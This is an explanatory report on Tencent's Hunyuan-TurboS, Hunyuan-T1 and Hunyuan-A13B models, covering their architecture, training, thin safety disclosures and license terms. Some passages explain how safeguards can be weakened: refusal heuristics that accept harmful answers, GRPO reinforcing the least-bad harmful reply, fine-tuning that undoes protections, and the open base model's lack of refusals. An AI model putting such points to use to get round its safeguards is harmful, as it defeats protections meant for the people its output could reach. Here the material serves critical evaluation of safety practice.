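# Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, Hunyuan-T1 and Hunyuan-A13B: Technical Reports, License and Safety Record

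## Hunyuan-T1 and its TurboS base: design and release

Hunyuan is a family of artificial intelligence models from Tencent, a technology company based in Shenzhen, China. Tencent runs WeChat, the Chinese app for messaging and other services, sells cloud computing, and is a major company in the global games industry. Fortune (2025) put its revenue for the first quarter of 2025 at 180 billion yuan, about $25 billion. The Hunyuan family includes models for text, images, video, 3D objects and translation. Tencent renamed it Tencent Hy in 2026.

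Tencent released three of the Hunyuan family's language models in the first half of 2025. Hunyuan-TurboS is a general model designed for quick answers. Hunyuan-T1 is a reasoning model that Tencent made by training TurboS further to write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Hunyuan-A13B is a smaller, open-weight model, which means people can download its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though the license may limit how they use them.

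Developers usually document a language model in a technical report, which covers how they built it and how it scored, and a model card, a page published with the model that covers what it is and how to use it. Either may include results on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behavior, refusals or resistance to misuse rather than ability or popularity with users.

The main dates are these:

- 17 February 2025: Tencent announced that selected users of its chatbot Yuanbao could try a reasoning model of its own, "Hunyuan Thinker", as an alternative to the one from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). This was T1-Preview.
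- 27 February 2025: Tencent released TurboS. The date comes from The Edge Malaysia's *Tencent releases new AI model, says replies faster than DeepSeek-R1* (2025); Tencent itself later wrote "the beginning of March".
- 21 March 2025: Tencent launched the full version of T1 with a statement on WeChat, which The Daily Star's *Tencent launches Hunyuan T1 reasoning model* covered.
- May 2025: Tencent published the TurboS technical report.
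- 27 June 2025: Tencent released A13B, by the account of Sharma, in *Tencent Hunyuan Launches First Open-Source Hybrid Reasoning Model*.
- September 2026: Tencent posted the A13B technical report to the preprint server arXiv. The model's own repository, Tencent's *Hunyuan A13B*, also links to a report.

Tencent has since moved on to newer models. It launched Hy3, with 295 billion parameters, in July 2026 (Tencent, 2026). In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, dated 29 August, the developer Simon Willison gives the open-weight model's size as 770 billion parameters (Willison, 2026).

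### How TurboS works

Most large language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of attention and feed-forward layers. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

Attention is good at recalling details because it has direct access to every earlier token, but this takes a lot of memory. Each attention layer has to store a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token. The key is what later tokens are compared against, and the value holds the information they retrieve. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token of the conversation.

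A Mamba layer avoids the growing store. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. In simplified form the update is

h(t) = a(t) · h(t−1) + b(t) · x(t)

where x(t) is the input from the new token, h is the memory, a(t) sets how much of the old memory survives and b(t) sets how much of the new token goes in. The hundred-thousandth token costs no more than the tenth. The price is that the layer cannot go back and reread anything: whatever the memory has lost is gone, at least for that layer.

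TurboS combines Mamba2 and attention layers. The technical report *Hunyuan-TurboS* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes a model of 128 layers: 57 Mamba2, 7 attention and 64 feed-forward. Each of these components counts as a separate layer, so an ordinary transformer of this depth would have 64 attention and 64 feed-forward layers. The team tried various mixtures under a fixed parameter budget, found that the share of attention layers strongly affected both quality and running cost, and settled on 5.5%.

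According to the team, the stack repeats two blocks, "AMF" (attention, Mamba2, feed-forward) and "MF" (Mamba2, feed-forward). These blocks alone cannot produce the stated totals of 7 attention, 57 Mamba2 and 64 feed-forward layers, because each block contains exactly one Mamba2 layer and one feed-forward layer, so those two counts should match. The overall total of 128 layers does not fit either, since seven AMF blocks take up 21 layers and leave 107, an odd number that two-layer MF blocks cannot fill. The totals do fit 64 pairs in which one attention or one Mamba2 layer precedes each feed-forward layer. The team gave no layer-by-layer list that would settle the arrangement. The memory savings are the same either way because they depend only on the number of attention layers.

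Using attention in 7 of 64 places instead of all 64 shrinks the key-value cache by a factor of about nine. Each attention layer has 8 key-value heads, so it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. If each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, a common choice, though the team did not state its own, one layer stores 4 kilobytes per token. At the full 256K tokens that TurboS can take in at once, 7 attention layers would need about 7 gigabytes for a single conversation, while 64 would need about 64 gigabytes. The Mamba2 layers also use memory, but the amount doesn't grow with the length of the text.

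Each attention layer has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one of the 8 key-value heads (grouped-query attention). This cuts the cache by another factor of eight compared with giving each query head its own keys and values.

The feed-forward layers of TurboS hold nearly all of its parameters and use a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". Each feed-forward layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 32 specialized experts, two of which process any given token. As a result, TurboS has 560 billion parameters in total but uses only 56 billion for each token, called its active parameters.

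The published dimensions are roughly consistent with both parameter counts. If an expert consists of three weight matrices of 5,120 by 17,024 numbers, as is usual in models of this kind, it has about 261 million parameters. Across 64 layers, the 33 experts in each layer total 552 billion parameters, and the three used for each token total 50 billion. Attention, Mamba2 and the other components account for the remaining few billion. The mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may require any expert, so the operator has to keep all 560 billion parameters loaded.

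The team acknowledged that the model could fall into repeating itself when the memory of its Mamba2 layers was stored in the usual 16-bit number formats. They attributed this to the low precision combined with Mamba's lack of a view over the whole text. Rounding in the update formula is a likely mechanism. A 16-bit format keeps about three significant digits, so if an entry in the memory is 100 and a new token should add 0.01, the sum rounds back to 100 and the update to that entry is lost. If the model loses track of what it has just written in this way, it may well repeat it.

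The team fixed this by storing the Mamba2 memory in 32 bits, which keeps about seven digits. The change cut the model's token use by 35% to 45% on hard mathematics and competition programming. The team also wrote that the quality of long texts now matched that of models with attention throughout, but it gave no repetition rates from before or after the change. Overall, the team measured a 1.8-fold speedup over Hunyuan-Turbo, Tencent's earlier model, which had no Mamba layers.

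### How Tencent trained T1

In February 2025, Tencent promoted TurboS for its speed. The Edge Malaysia reported that Tencent contrasted the model, which could begin a reply within a second, with "slow thinking" models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's own T1. Three weeks later, Tencent released a slow-thinking model built on TurboS.

The fullest account of T1's training is Tencent's launch post, which DQIndia's *Meet Tencent’s ‘Hunyuan-T1’* reprints. According to the post, T1-Preview used a different, "medium-scale" Hunyuan base. The February preview was therefore a different model from the March release, rather than an earlier version of it.

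Language models are trained in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with good answers, and continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's own answers are scored and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Tencent wrote that 96.7% of the computing power for T1's post-training went into RL, which indicates that it expected the improvement to come mainly from RL. The percentage leaves out the pre-training of TurboS, which would normally take far more computing power than post-training, and Tencent gave no absolute figure, so the percentage doesn't show how much RL the model received.

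The training problems covered mathematics, logic, science and code, and Tencent checked T1's answers against known correct ones. It used curriculum learning, starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones. As the problems got harder, it raised the length of text the model could work with, so that T1 would learn to reason without wasting tokens. Tencent also used two older RL techniques: data replay, which brings back earlier examples, and periodic policy resetting, which restarts the model at intervals from a saved state. It credited them with improving long-term training stability by more than 50%, but didn't define stability or say how it measured it.

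For questions with no single right answer, Tencent combined scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers, with scores from an early version of T1-Preview, which graded T1's output. Tencent called the second method self-rewarding. It needs no human grader for each answer, but T1-Preview was built on a smaller base model than T1, and any mistake it could not detect would have gone unpenalized unless the reward model caught it. Tencent did not report how often T1-Preview's grades matched human ratings.

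### Launch scores

Tencent's launch post gives five scores on public benchmarks. The table lists them beside the scores in *Hunyuan-TurboS* for the TurboS version of 16 April 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | T1 at launch | TurboS, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 96.2 | 90.0 on the larger MATH set |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 64.9 | 43.0 |
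| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in 14 fields | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests, with a language model as judge | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The comparison is rough because T1 was built on an earlier version of TurboS than the one compared here, Tencent had since used T1 to help make training data for TurboS, and the LiveCodeBench problems may come from different months. Still, the results fit the models' training. T1 is far ahead in programming and clearly ahead in science and knowledge, but the two are level on Arena-Hard, which scores answers by a judge's preference.

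Tencent listed Arena-Hard under "alignment" tasks. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system's goals and conduct are what its developers and users intend, including when someone tries to misuse it. Tencent uses the word more narrowly, to mean that people like the answers. T1's score of 91.9 is therefore little evidence of whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

Tencent made fairly modest claims for T1 against its competitors. It ranked T1 second to OpenAI's o1 on MMLU-Pro and just behind DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. In Tencent's internal human evaluation, T1 was about equal to R1, with a slight edge in following cultural and creative instructions, summarizing text and acting as an agent.

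### Access and documentation

Users accessed T1 through Tencent's servers. The Decoder listed paid developer access on Tencent Cloud and a demo on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. An outside user's launch notice on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, also linked to Tencent's own trial page. CIW's *Tencent Debuts More Cost-effective LLM to DeepSeek-R1* gave the price as a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's standard rate.

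Catalog sites disagree about whether the public could also download the model. LLM Reference's *Hunyuan T1* lists it as "open weights", and ApX's *Hunyuan T1* lists it as "closed weights". Neither page is reliable on the details. LLM Reference gives T1 52 billion active parameters and 16 experts, but its base, TurboS, has 56 billion active parameters and 32 specialized experts plus a shared one. The 52 billion figure matches an older open model, Hunyuan-Large. ApX estimates 70 billion parameters and gives two different context lengths.

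Tencent's own pages support the description "closed". In May 2025, Tencent's Hugging Face demo, *Hunyuan-T1*, consisted of five files totaling about 10 kilobytes: a short program, a picture and some settings. A model the size of TurboS would take up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. The demo's README, where a model card would normally go, contained only Hugging Face's template text with a title and a brief Chinese tagline filled in. Tencent had not edited it since launch day.

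Tencent's Hugging Face listings from autumn 2025 also suggest that it had not released the weights of T1 or TurboS. Tencent grouped its language models there into collections for A13B, for translation and for a series of small models, with none for T1 or TurboS. Of the 59 models it had on the site, the 29 least recently updated include four versions of A13B but no model named T1 or TurboS. The Chatbot Arena ranking in *Hunyuan-TurboS* lists TurboS as "Proprietary".

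The Hunyuan-TurboS technical report mentions T1 several times and describes using it as a tool, but it cites no T1 paper, although it does cite one for Hunyuan-Large. This strongly suggests that Tencent never wrote a separate technical report for T1, since the TurboS team would have had every reason to cite it, but one could still exist.

### Safety claims at launch

Tencent's one specific safety-related claim for T1 was about hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false or unsupported statements as fact. The Daily Star relayed a claim of a low hallucination rate. The narrower claim on Product Hunt was "Low Hallucination in Summaries", along with "trustworthy and reliable outputs".

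That notice gave no figure for the claim, and the launch post that DQIndia reprinted does not mention hallucination. To support the claim, Tencent would have had to publish a set of documents, the share of T1's summaries that contained something not in those documents, and the same figure for a competitor. The closest evidence in the post is T1's slight edge over DeepSeek-R1 at summarizing in the internal evaluation. This is weak support because people may prefer a summary that reads well, and Tencent released neither the test material nor the scores.

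The post's only other statement related to safety is that further training had aligned T1 more closely with human preferences. The evidence for this was the self-rewarding scheme and scores like the one on Arena-Hard. The post reports no safety benchmarks, refusal rates or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and it does not discuss misuse.

Outsiders could have tested some of this through the demo or the paid service, but without downloadable weights they could not keep a copy of the March version. Tencent kept updating T1. According to a reseller's page, T1's successor, *Hunyuan 2.0 thinking 20251109*, replaced a T1 version dated 22 August 2025, so a test in September would have measured a different model from the one Tencent described at launch.

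## The TurboS and A13B technical reports: training and safety

The Tencent Hunyuan Team wrote the technical reports for both TurboS and A13B. The two models share much of their training method, which *Hunyuan-TurboS* describes more fully, especially on safety.

### Post-training TurboS

Post-training for TurboS began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 3 million examples in 13 topics. The team drew mathematics problems from textbooks and competitions, turned code from public repositories into programming exercises, and had specialists label data for finance, law and medicine. The team classed mathematics, coding, science and logic as reasoning data, and the other topics, including safety, as non-reasoning data.

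On reasoning problems, the team wanted TurboS to think at length only when it had to. It built a separate teacher model to write examples of this, in four steps:

1. The team trained a base model to solve reasoning problems with short chains of thought, then had it attempt every problem in the reasoning data.
2. If the short answer was correct, it became a training example for the teacher.
3. If the short answer was wrong, T1 received the problem and the failed attempt and continued the reasoning from there. The team converted T1's continuation to the short style and repeated the process until an answer was correct.
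4. The team joined the failed attempts and the correct one into a single, longer training example.

The teacher then went through RL, which rewarded long reasoning on hard problems and short reasoning on easy ones. Among equally correct answers, those with shorter chains of thought received higher rewards. On 6,000 test prompts, 30% of them from science and mathematics, the finished TurboS averaged 1,208 tokens per answer, compared with 2,284 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2,979 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B.

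The team mostly used short chains of thought for non-reasoning data, so TurboS probably learned to handle dangerous requests with little written reasoning. The team did not report whether more reasoning would change how often the model refused them.

After SFT, TurboS and other Hunyuan models, including Hunyuan-Large, Hunyuan-Turbo and T1, answered the same prompts. A panel of judge models compared the answers in pairs for accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, conciseness and adherence to instructions. Human experts reviewed the results, identified TurboS's weaknesses and prepared better answers, often for prompts on which it had lost the comparison. The team trained TurboS on these answers and repeated the cycle.

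This process could catch harmful answers, but the team built the judges from TurboS, so they may share its blind spots. Regularly checking the judges against human experts would reduce that risk. The judges also only compare answers with each other, so if TurboS and T1 both comply with a dangerous request, neither clearly loses on harmlessness. The team did not publish how much weight harmlessness carried or how often TurboS lost on it.

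### Reinforcement learning and the least bad answer

Post-training ended with two stages of RL. The reasoning stage used 300,000 training items, with code, mathematics, and logic and science in a 2:2:1 ratio. The general stage used 160,000 prompts in 12 areas, including translation, creative writing, role-play and safety. The team kept 10% reasoning data in this stage.

The scoring method depended on the task. A small classifier compared mathematics answers with known correct ones, and a sandbox with no access to outside files or networks ran the model's code against tests. For most other prompts, a reward model compared the answer with a reference answer. The team trained this reward model on about 200,000 pairs of answers labeled by people, who agreed with one another more than 93% of the time.

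Both stages used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The TurboS team wrongly expanded the abbreviation as "Generative Reward Preference Optimization", but cited the same paper. The older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

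Here r(i) is the reward for answer i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A(i) is the answer's "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. A bad answer can therefore have a positive advantage if the others are worse.

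Suppose TurboS gives four poor answers, with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is √((3 × 0.05² + 0.15²) / 4), or about 0.087. The three worst answers are 0.05 below the mean, so each gets an advantage of −0.05 / 0.087, or about −0.58. The fourth is 0.15 above the mean, so it gets 0.15 / 0.087, or about 1.73, and training makes it more likely even though it is poor. Dividing by 3 instead of 4 when computing the standard deviation would give it an advantage of 1.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists how the standard deviation is computed among the influences on the estimate.

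The size of the gap doesn't matter in this example. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.11 would also give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In safety training, all four answers might contain dangerous instructions, and GRPO would reinforce a slightly vaguer one if the reward model scored it highest. It would reinforce a refusal only if the group included one and the reward model ranked it first.

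The TurboS report notes that the usual formula can reward poor answers. Its remedy, "group reward adjustment", rescales the rewards in each group so that undesirable answers get negative advantages and desirable ones get positive advantages. The report gives no formula for this. Rescaling alone cannot work if GRPO then subtracts the group mean, because the best answer in a group will still get a positive advantage unless all the answers tie. The adjustment therefore needs a standard from outside the group. One option would be to subtract a fixed pass mark of 0.5 instead of the mean. The four answers would then get advantages of −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, and training would discourage them all.

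*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO can also penalize wrong answers to easy prompts too lightly, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is correct 90% of the time. A wrong answer is 0.9 below the model's true average. But any group of four that includes a wrong answer has a mean of at most 0.75, so GRPO treats the wrong answer as at most 0.75 below average. If safety prompts behave the same way, GRPO would be weak at removing rare failures from a model that already refuses most dangerous requests. Larger groups reduce the error. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question to train R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but the TurboS team did not state its group size.

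The team also dropped prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed, because GRPO learns from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. The team described this filtering as a general practice across domains. If it included safety prompts, it would have removed from RL any dangerous request that TurboS always complied with, and other stages of training would have had to correct the behavior.

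### How A13B differs

A13B is a smaller model for users with limited computing resources. According to the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*, which Tencent first released with the model in June 2025, A13B has 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Each of its 32 layers has one shared expert and 64 specialized experts, eight of which process each token. TurboS uses two of its 32 specialized experts per token. A13B's experts are much smaller. Based on the published dimensions, they have about 38 million parameters each, compared with about 261 million in TurboS. The team found that models with no shared expert did worse, but using more than one brought little benefit.

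At two bytes per parameter, A13B takes up about 160 gigabytes, compared with more than a terabyte for TurboS. Tencent recommends four Nvidia H20 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of memory, to run A13B with its full 256K-token context.

A13B went through SFT and RL for reasoning first, then SFT and RL for general tasks, whereas TurboS learned reasoning and general topics together in SFT before it started RL. A13B's reasoning RL used 150,000 problems and rewarded correct final answers and working code. It dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, which Tencent had kept for TurboS. The reward did not discourage harmful content, so any safety training in A13B's post-training had to come from the general stages.

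In the general RL stage, a larger language model rated A13B's answers for style, coherence and adaptability. The A13B technical report does not list harmlessness as a criterion, although TurboS's judges scored answers for it.

TurboS adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically, while A13B's users can turn the chain of thought, which is on by default, on or off by adding a short tag to the prompt. The team taught A13B both modes by training it on examples with written reasoning and examples with the reasoning section left empty.

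On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, A13B scored 87.3 with slow thinking and 30.6 with fast thinking. Its refusals could also differ between modes, so a safety evaluation would need to cover both.

Tencent also trained A13B to plan and use software tools. In slow-thinking mode it scored 78.3 on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL v3, against 70.8 for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 67.8 for OpenAI's o1. The report's safety statement is about the model's responses and does not mention harmful use of tools.

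### The safety statements side by side

The TurboS report has three sentences about safety in supervised fine-tuning and one about safety in reinforcement learning, and it separately lists harmlessness as a judging criterion. The A13B report has one sentence on safety, which closely resembles the TurboS report's sentence on safety in reinforcement learning.

| Training step or result | TurboS report | A13B report |
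| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety topic in SFT | Yes, with nearly 1,000 categories | No entry among eight general domains |
| Classifier to find risky data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Red team | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Harmlessness as a judging criterion | Yes, one of six | Not mentioned |
| Preference pairs for safety in RL | Yes, using classifiers and refusal heuristics | Yes, using classifiers and refusal heuristics |
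| Safety benchmark results | None | None |

The A13B team may have done more than it described. Its list of general SFT domains may be incomplete, since it also omits finance, law and medicine, which appear in the RL stage. Much of the RL description closely matches TurboS's, which suggests the team reused data or scoring systems. But the report does not establish whether the team trained A13B on any of TurboS's SFT examples for safety.

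With a long list of safety categories, a team can count its examples for each kind of harm and add more where there are few. The TurboS team published neither the categories nor the number of examples in each, so safety could account for 3,000 or 300,000 of its 3 million SFT examples.

The team wrote only that the risk classifier "continuously identifies risky data", without explaining what happened to the data or how often the classifier made mistakes. The classifier could have found dangerous prompts that needed safe answers, or removed harmful answers before the model learned from them.

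Red-teaming gives more direct evidence, because testers see whether their attacks work. The TurboS team did not report who the testers were, how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded or whether they retested the model after fixes. Elsewhere in both reports, "adversarial" refers to the choice of training prompts. The TurboS team, for instance, used it for prompts that drew inconsistent answers.

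Preference pairs can teach a model to refuse. A typical pair consists of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and training favors the safe one. Both teams identified safe answers with classifiers and "refusal heuristics". They did not define these heuristics, which are probably simple rules that look for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Such rules take little compute, but they may accept an answer that begins with an apology and then gives dangerous instructions. They may also favor refusing a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Measuring these errors requires testing how often the model complies with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and neither report gives either rate.

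DeepSeek disclosed more about this part of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. This model scored each response separately, which avoids preferring the less harmful of two harmful answers, although GRPO would still compare the scores within a group. DeepSeek also checked the chain of thought for harmful content. The Tencent reports do not say whether their safety scoring covered the chain of thought, which A13B writes by default.

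### What the "alignment" scores measure

The TurboS team evaluated the finished model on 23 benchmarks and grouped some of them under "Alignment", which it defined as "alignment with human preferences on general topics". Besides Arena-Hard, it named AlpacaEval, where TurboS scored 76.0; AlignBench, where it scored 8.8 out of 10; and MT-Bench, where it scored 9.3 out of 10. All four use language models to judge qualities such as helpfulness in answers to mostly ordinary requests, so the other three are no better evidence than Arena-Hard of how the model handles dangerous ones.

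Two other results have some bearing on safety. TurboS scored 81.8 on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows the system message, the instructions an operator sets before a conversation begins. Operators can use these instructions to restrict a model, but following them is safe only if the instructions are. TurboS also scored 69.6 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score is relevant to hallucination, which the team tried to reduce with models that detect unsupported statements, but it doesn't measure how often TurboS invents facts in longer answers.

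The A13B team had no "alignment" category. It tested the finished model on 21 benchmarks in each thinking mode and on four more for long texts. These cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, instruction-following and tool use, but none tests safety. Neither technical report has a section on the model's limitations.

### The A13B model card and base model

Tencent published a model card for A13B on Hugging Face with installation commands, benchmark scores, hardware advice and a contact address. The card has no section on limitations, safety advice or uses to avoid. One paragraph recommends the model for academic research, low-cost AI products and "innovative application exploration", which is the closest the card comes to listing intended uses. Its only warning about output quality concerns a compressed format for the key-value cache. The card links to the license, which has its own rules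 on use.

Tencent's (2025) code repository for A13B also gives guidance on further training and on compressed versions of the model, again without safety advice. The compressed versions scored close to the original in Tencent's mathematics and reasoning tests, but Tencent reported no test of whether compression changed their refusals.

The lack of advice on further training matters because training can weaken a model's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that fine-tuning can undo the protections of a public model, but Tencent's model card for A13B has no such warning.

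Alongside the finished model, Tencent released the base model, Hunyuan-A13B-Pretrain, which had not gone through the SFT and RL described above. Base models are useful for research because they let outsiders study and design post-training. But this one lacks the safety preferences that A13B learned in RL, so a user who wants a model without refusals would not have to remove those preferences first.

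Developers can limit what a base model knows by removing hazardous text from its pre-training data. The TurboS and A13B reports both describe removing duplicates and low-quality text, and the A13B team added 250 billion tokens of high-quality text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Neither mentions removing text on dangerous subjects such as weapons.

On 30 July 2025, Tencent released four smaller models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Tencent's *Hunyuan 1.8B Instruct* (2025) describes their training strategies as similar to A13B's.

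## The Hunyuan-A13B license: who may use the model and for what

The Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement, which covers A13B, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea and requires very large companies to ask Tencent for permission. It also forbids a range of uses, although A13B's model card lists no uses to avoid.

On Hugging Face, the files of Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct* include Tencent's own license, labeled "tencent-hunyuan-a13b". IntuitionLabs, which checked the terms on 5 September 2026, also lists A13B under the community license in its commercial guide *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) and reports the license's main restrictions. The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning* incorrectly reported that the model came under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few conditions.

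Tencent's licenses for two other Hunyuan models show the usual wording in full. One covers HunyuanImage 3.0, an image model released on 28 September 2025 (Tencent, 2025), and the other covers Hunyuan3D 2.1, a 3D model released two weeks before A13B (Tencent, 2025). The two texts are nearly identical and match the A13B terms that IntuitionLabs reports, except that the 3D license has a much lower user threshold. A13B's text may differ from them in other details.

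### Territory

People accept the terms of the sibling licenses by clicking to agree or by using, copying, changing or sharing any part of the model, including through an online service. The licenses let them do these things for free, but only inside the "Territory", which is the world except the EU, the UK and South Korea.

Users also may not use, distribute or display the model's output outside the Territory. Read literally, this term would bar a company in Texas from sending a client in Paris a report that the model wrote. Tencent claims no rights in output, so its complaint against the company would rest on the company's agreement to the license terms. The client, who only read the report, has probably not agreed to them.

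Arunderan, in *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post about Tencent's video model, asked whether someone living in the EU could use it to make videos, publish them or sell them. Under the wording of the two sibling licenses, the answer would be no.

A start-up in Seoul, for example, would have no license to run A13B there for a customer-service chatbot. Renting a server in Singapore would not help, because its customers would still be using the output in Korea. The limit depends on where the model and its output are used, so the company could run A13B from an office in Tokyo for Japanese customers, as long as no output reached Korea. To serve Korean customers, it would need a separate agreement with Tencent.

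Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in either sibling license. A13B's model card and Tencent's code repository for the model do not mention the exclusion.

The dates only partly support AI regulation as the explanation. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, five weeks after A13B's release, and providers of models already on the EU market had until August 2027 to comply. Tencent may have wanted to avoid those duties in advance.

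The guess fits South Korea less well. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Tencent (2024) had already excluded the country in its HunyuanVideo license of 3 December 2024. Tencent could have anticipated the bill, which was already pending, but the UK had no general AI law to anticipate.

Data protection law is another possible explanation. All three places had strict rules on personal data before Tencent wrote these licenses, and text collected from the web usually contains personal data. But Brazil has a similar law, and Tencent did not exclude Brazil.

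### Large companies

A company needs Tencent's permission to use A13B if its products had more than 100 million monthly active users in May 2025, the calendar month before the model's release.

Under the wording of the image license, a US company whose apps had 150 million users in May 2025 would have no right even to test A13B internally until Tencent expressly agreed. Tencent could refuse for any reason, and the license sets no deadline for a reply. All the company's products count toward the user total, including those unrelated to AI. A rival that had 80 million users that month would need no permission, even if it has since grown to 150 million.

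The threshold mostly affects Tencent's largest potential competitors. According to IntuitionLabs, Meta's similar rule for its Llama 4 models sets the limit at 700 million users and also counts the users of affiliated companies. Tencent set the limit for its 3D model at only 1 million, which would apply to many mid-sized companies.

### Training other models on A13B's output

Users may not use A13B or its output "to improve any other AI model". This clause stops developers from training a competing model on A13B's answers, a common practice called distillation. IntuitionLabs notes that Meta had a similar rule for Llama 2 but later replaced it with a requirement to put "Llama" in the name of the resulting model.

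A researcher in Brazil is inside the Territory and far below the user threshold, so she can run A13B freely. Suppose she has it write 50,000 worked solutions to math problems, then fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. This appears to break the rule, because Qwen is another AI model and the sibling licenses make no exception for research.

She might defend herself by arguing that the training made her version of Qwen a derivative of A13B. The sibling licenses allow users to improve "Model Derivatives", which they define to include any model trained on Hunyuan output to perform similarly. The argument would be stronger for a new model trained from scratch to imitate A13B, since Qwen already existed as a separate model. Even if she won, she could share the result only inside the Territory and under Tencent's use restrictions. Asking Tencent first would be safer.

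She could still use the answers for other research, such as measuring how often A13B makes mistakes. But if she quoted them in a paper, she would have to consider the territorial clause, because people in Europe would read it.

### Sharing the model and losing the license

People who pass on the model or a modified version have several duties under the sibling licenses:

- They must give recipients a copy of the license, include Tencent's copyright notice and mark the files they changed.
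- They must write the use restrictions, including the ban on improving other models, into their own agreements with users.
- If they build a service on the model, they must tell users who provides it and state that Tencent is not affiliated with it.

Tencent encourages but does not require licensees to label products "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan". People who receive the model as part of a finished product are exempt from the distribution duties.

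Users own the modifications they make. Tencent offers no warranty, and users must defend the company against claims that arise from their use of the model. If a user breaks the terms, Tencent may end the license, and the user must stop using the model and delete it. A user who sues anyone for infringing the user's intellectual property through the model or its output loses the license automatically. Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and only Hong Kong courts can hear disputes.

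### Prohibited uses

Both sibling licenses come with the same acceptable use policy, a list of 20 forbidden uses that Tencent last changed on 5 November 2024. A13B's policy is probably the same, since Tencent released the model after that date. IntuitionLabs confirms that it includes the bans on high-stakes automated decisions and unlicensed professional work. The 20 items fall into six groups:

| Group | Forbidden uses |
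| --- | --- |
| Attacks and military use | Malware; violent extremism or terrorism; any military purpose |
| Harm to people | Harming oneself or others; using output to cause harm; exploiting minors; harassment or defamation; harmful release of personal data; discrimination; exploiting vulnerable groups |
| Deception | Falsehoods meant to hurt people or sway elections; fake reviews and engagement; impersonation; posting machine-written content publicly without saying so |
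| Decisions and professional work | High-stakes automated decisions, for example in policing, health, credit or hiring; practicing a profession without a required license |
| Safeguards | Overriding or getting around Tencent's safety measures |
| Law, place and custom | Breaking any law; use outside the Territory; violating the social ethics or moral standards of other countries |

The first group is the most relevant to severe misuse. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons aren't mentioned in any of the 20 items, but someone who used A13B to help make a nerve agent would still break the bans on harming others and on illegal use. The military ban has no exceptions, so it would cover an army's payroll system as well as its weapons.

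The license also bans getting around safeguards. This covers prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, known as jailbreaks, and probably fine-tuning that removes those refusals. Tencent makes no exception for safety research, so a tester who tries to jailbreak A13B to report its weaknesses may be breaking the license. The ban has little effect on use of the base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

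Some of the license's wording is very broad. In *License...?*, a Hugging Face discussion of a Hunyuan image model, CyborgPaloma asked who decides what violates the moral standards of other countries. The user also objected that the rule on high-stakes decisions would keep the model out of important work even when people used it responsibly. This objection overstates the rule, which bans automated decisions. A doctor who used A13B to summarize research but made her own decision would probably comply.

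Another user replied that the terms were mainly a way for the vendor to avoid responsibility for what users generate. The clauses that make users solely responsible for output support this reading, but the bans are still binding.

### Enforcement after download

Tencent cannot see what people do with A13B on their own computers, and it cannot take the weights back. The *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct* model card gives commands that download the model automatically, without checking who or where the user is. In September 2026, the card showed 42,481 downloads for the previous month. If Tencent ended someone's license, it would have no direct way to confirm that the person had deleted every copy.

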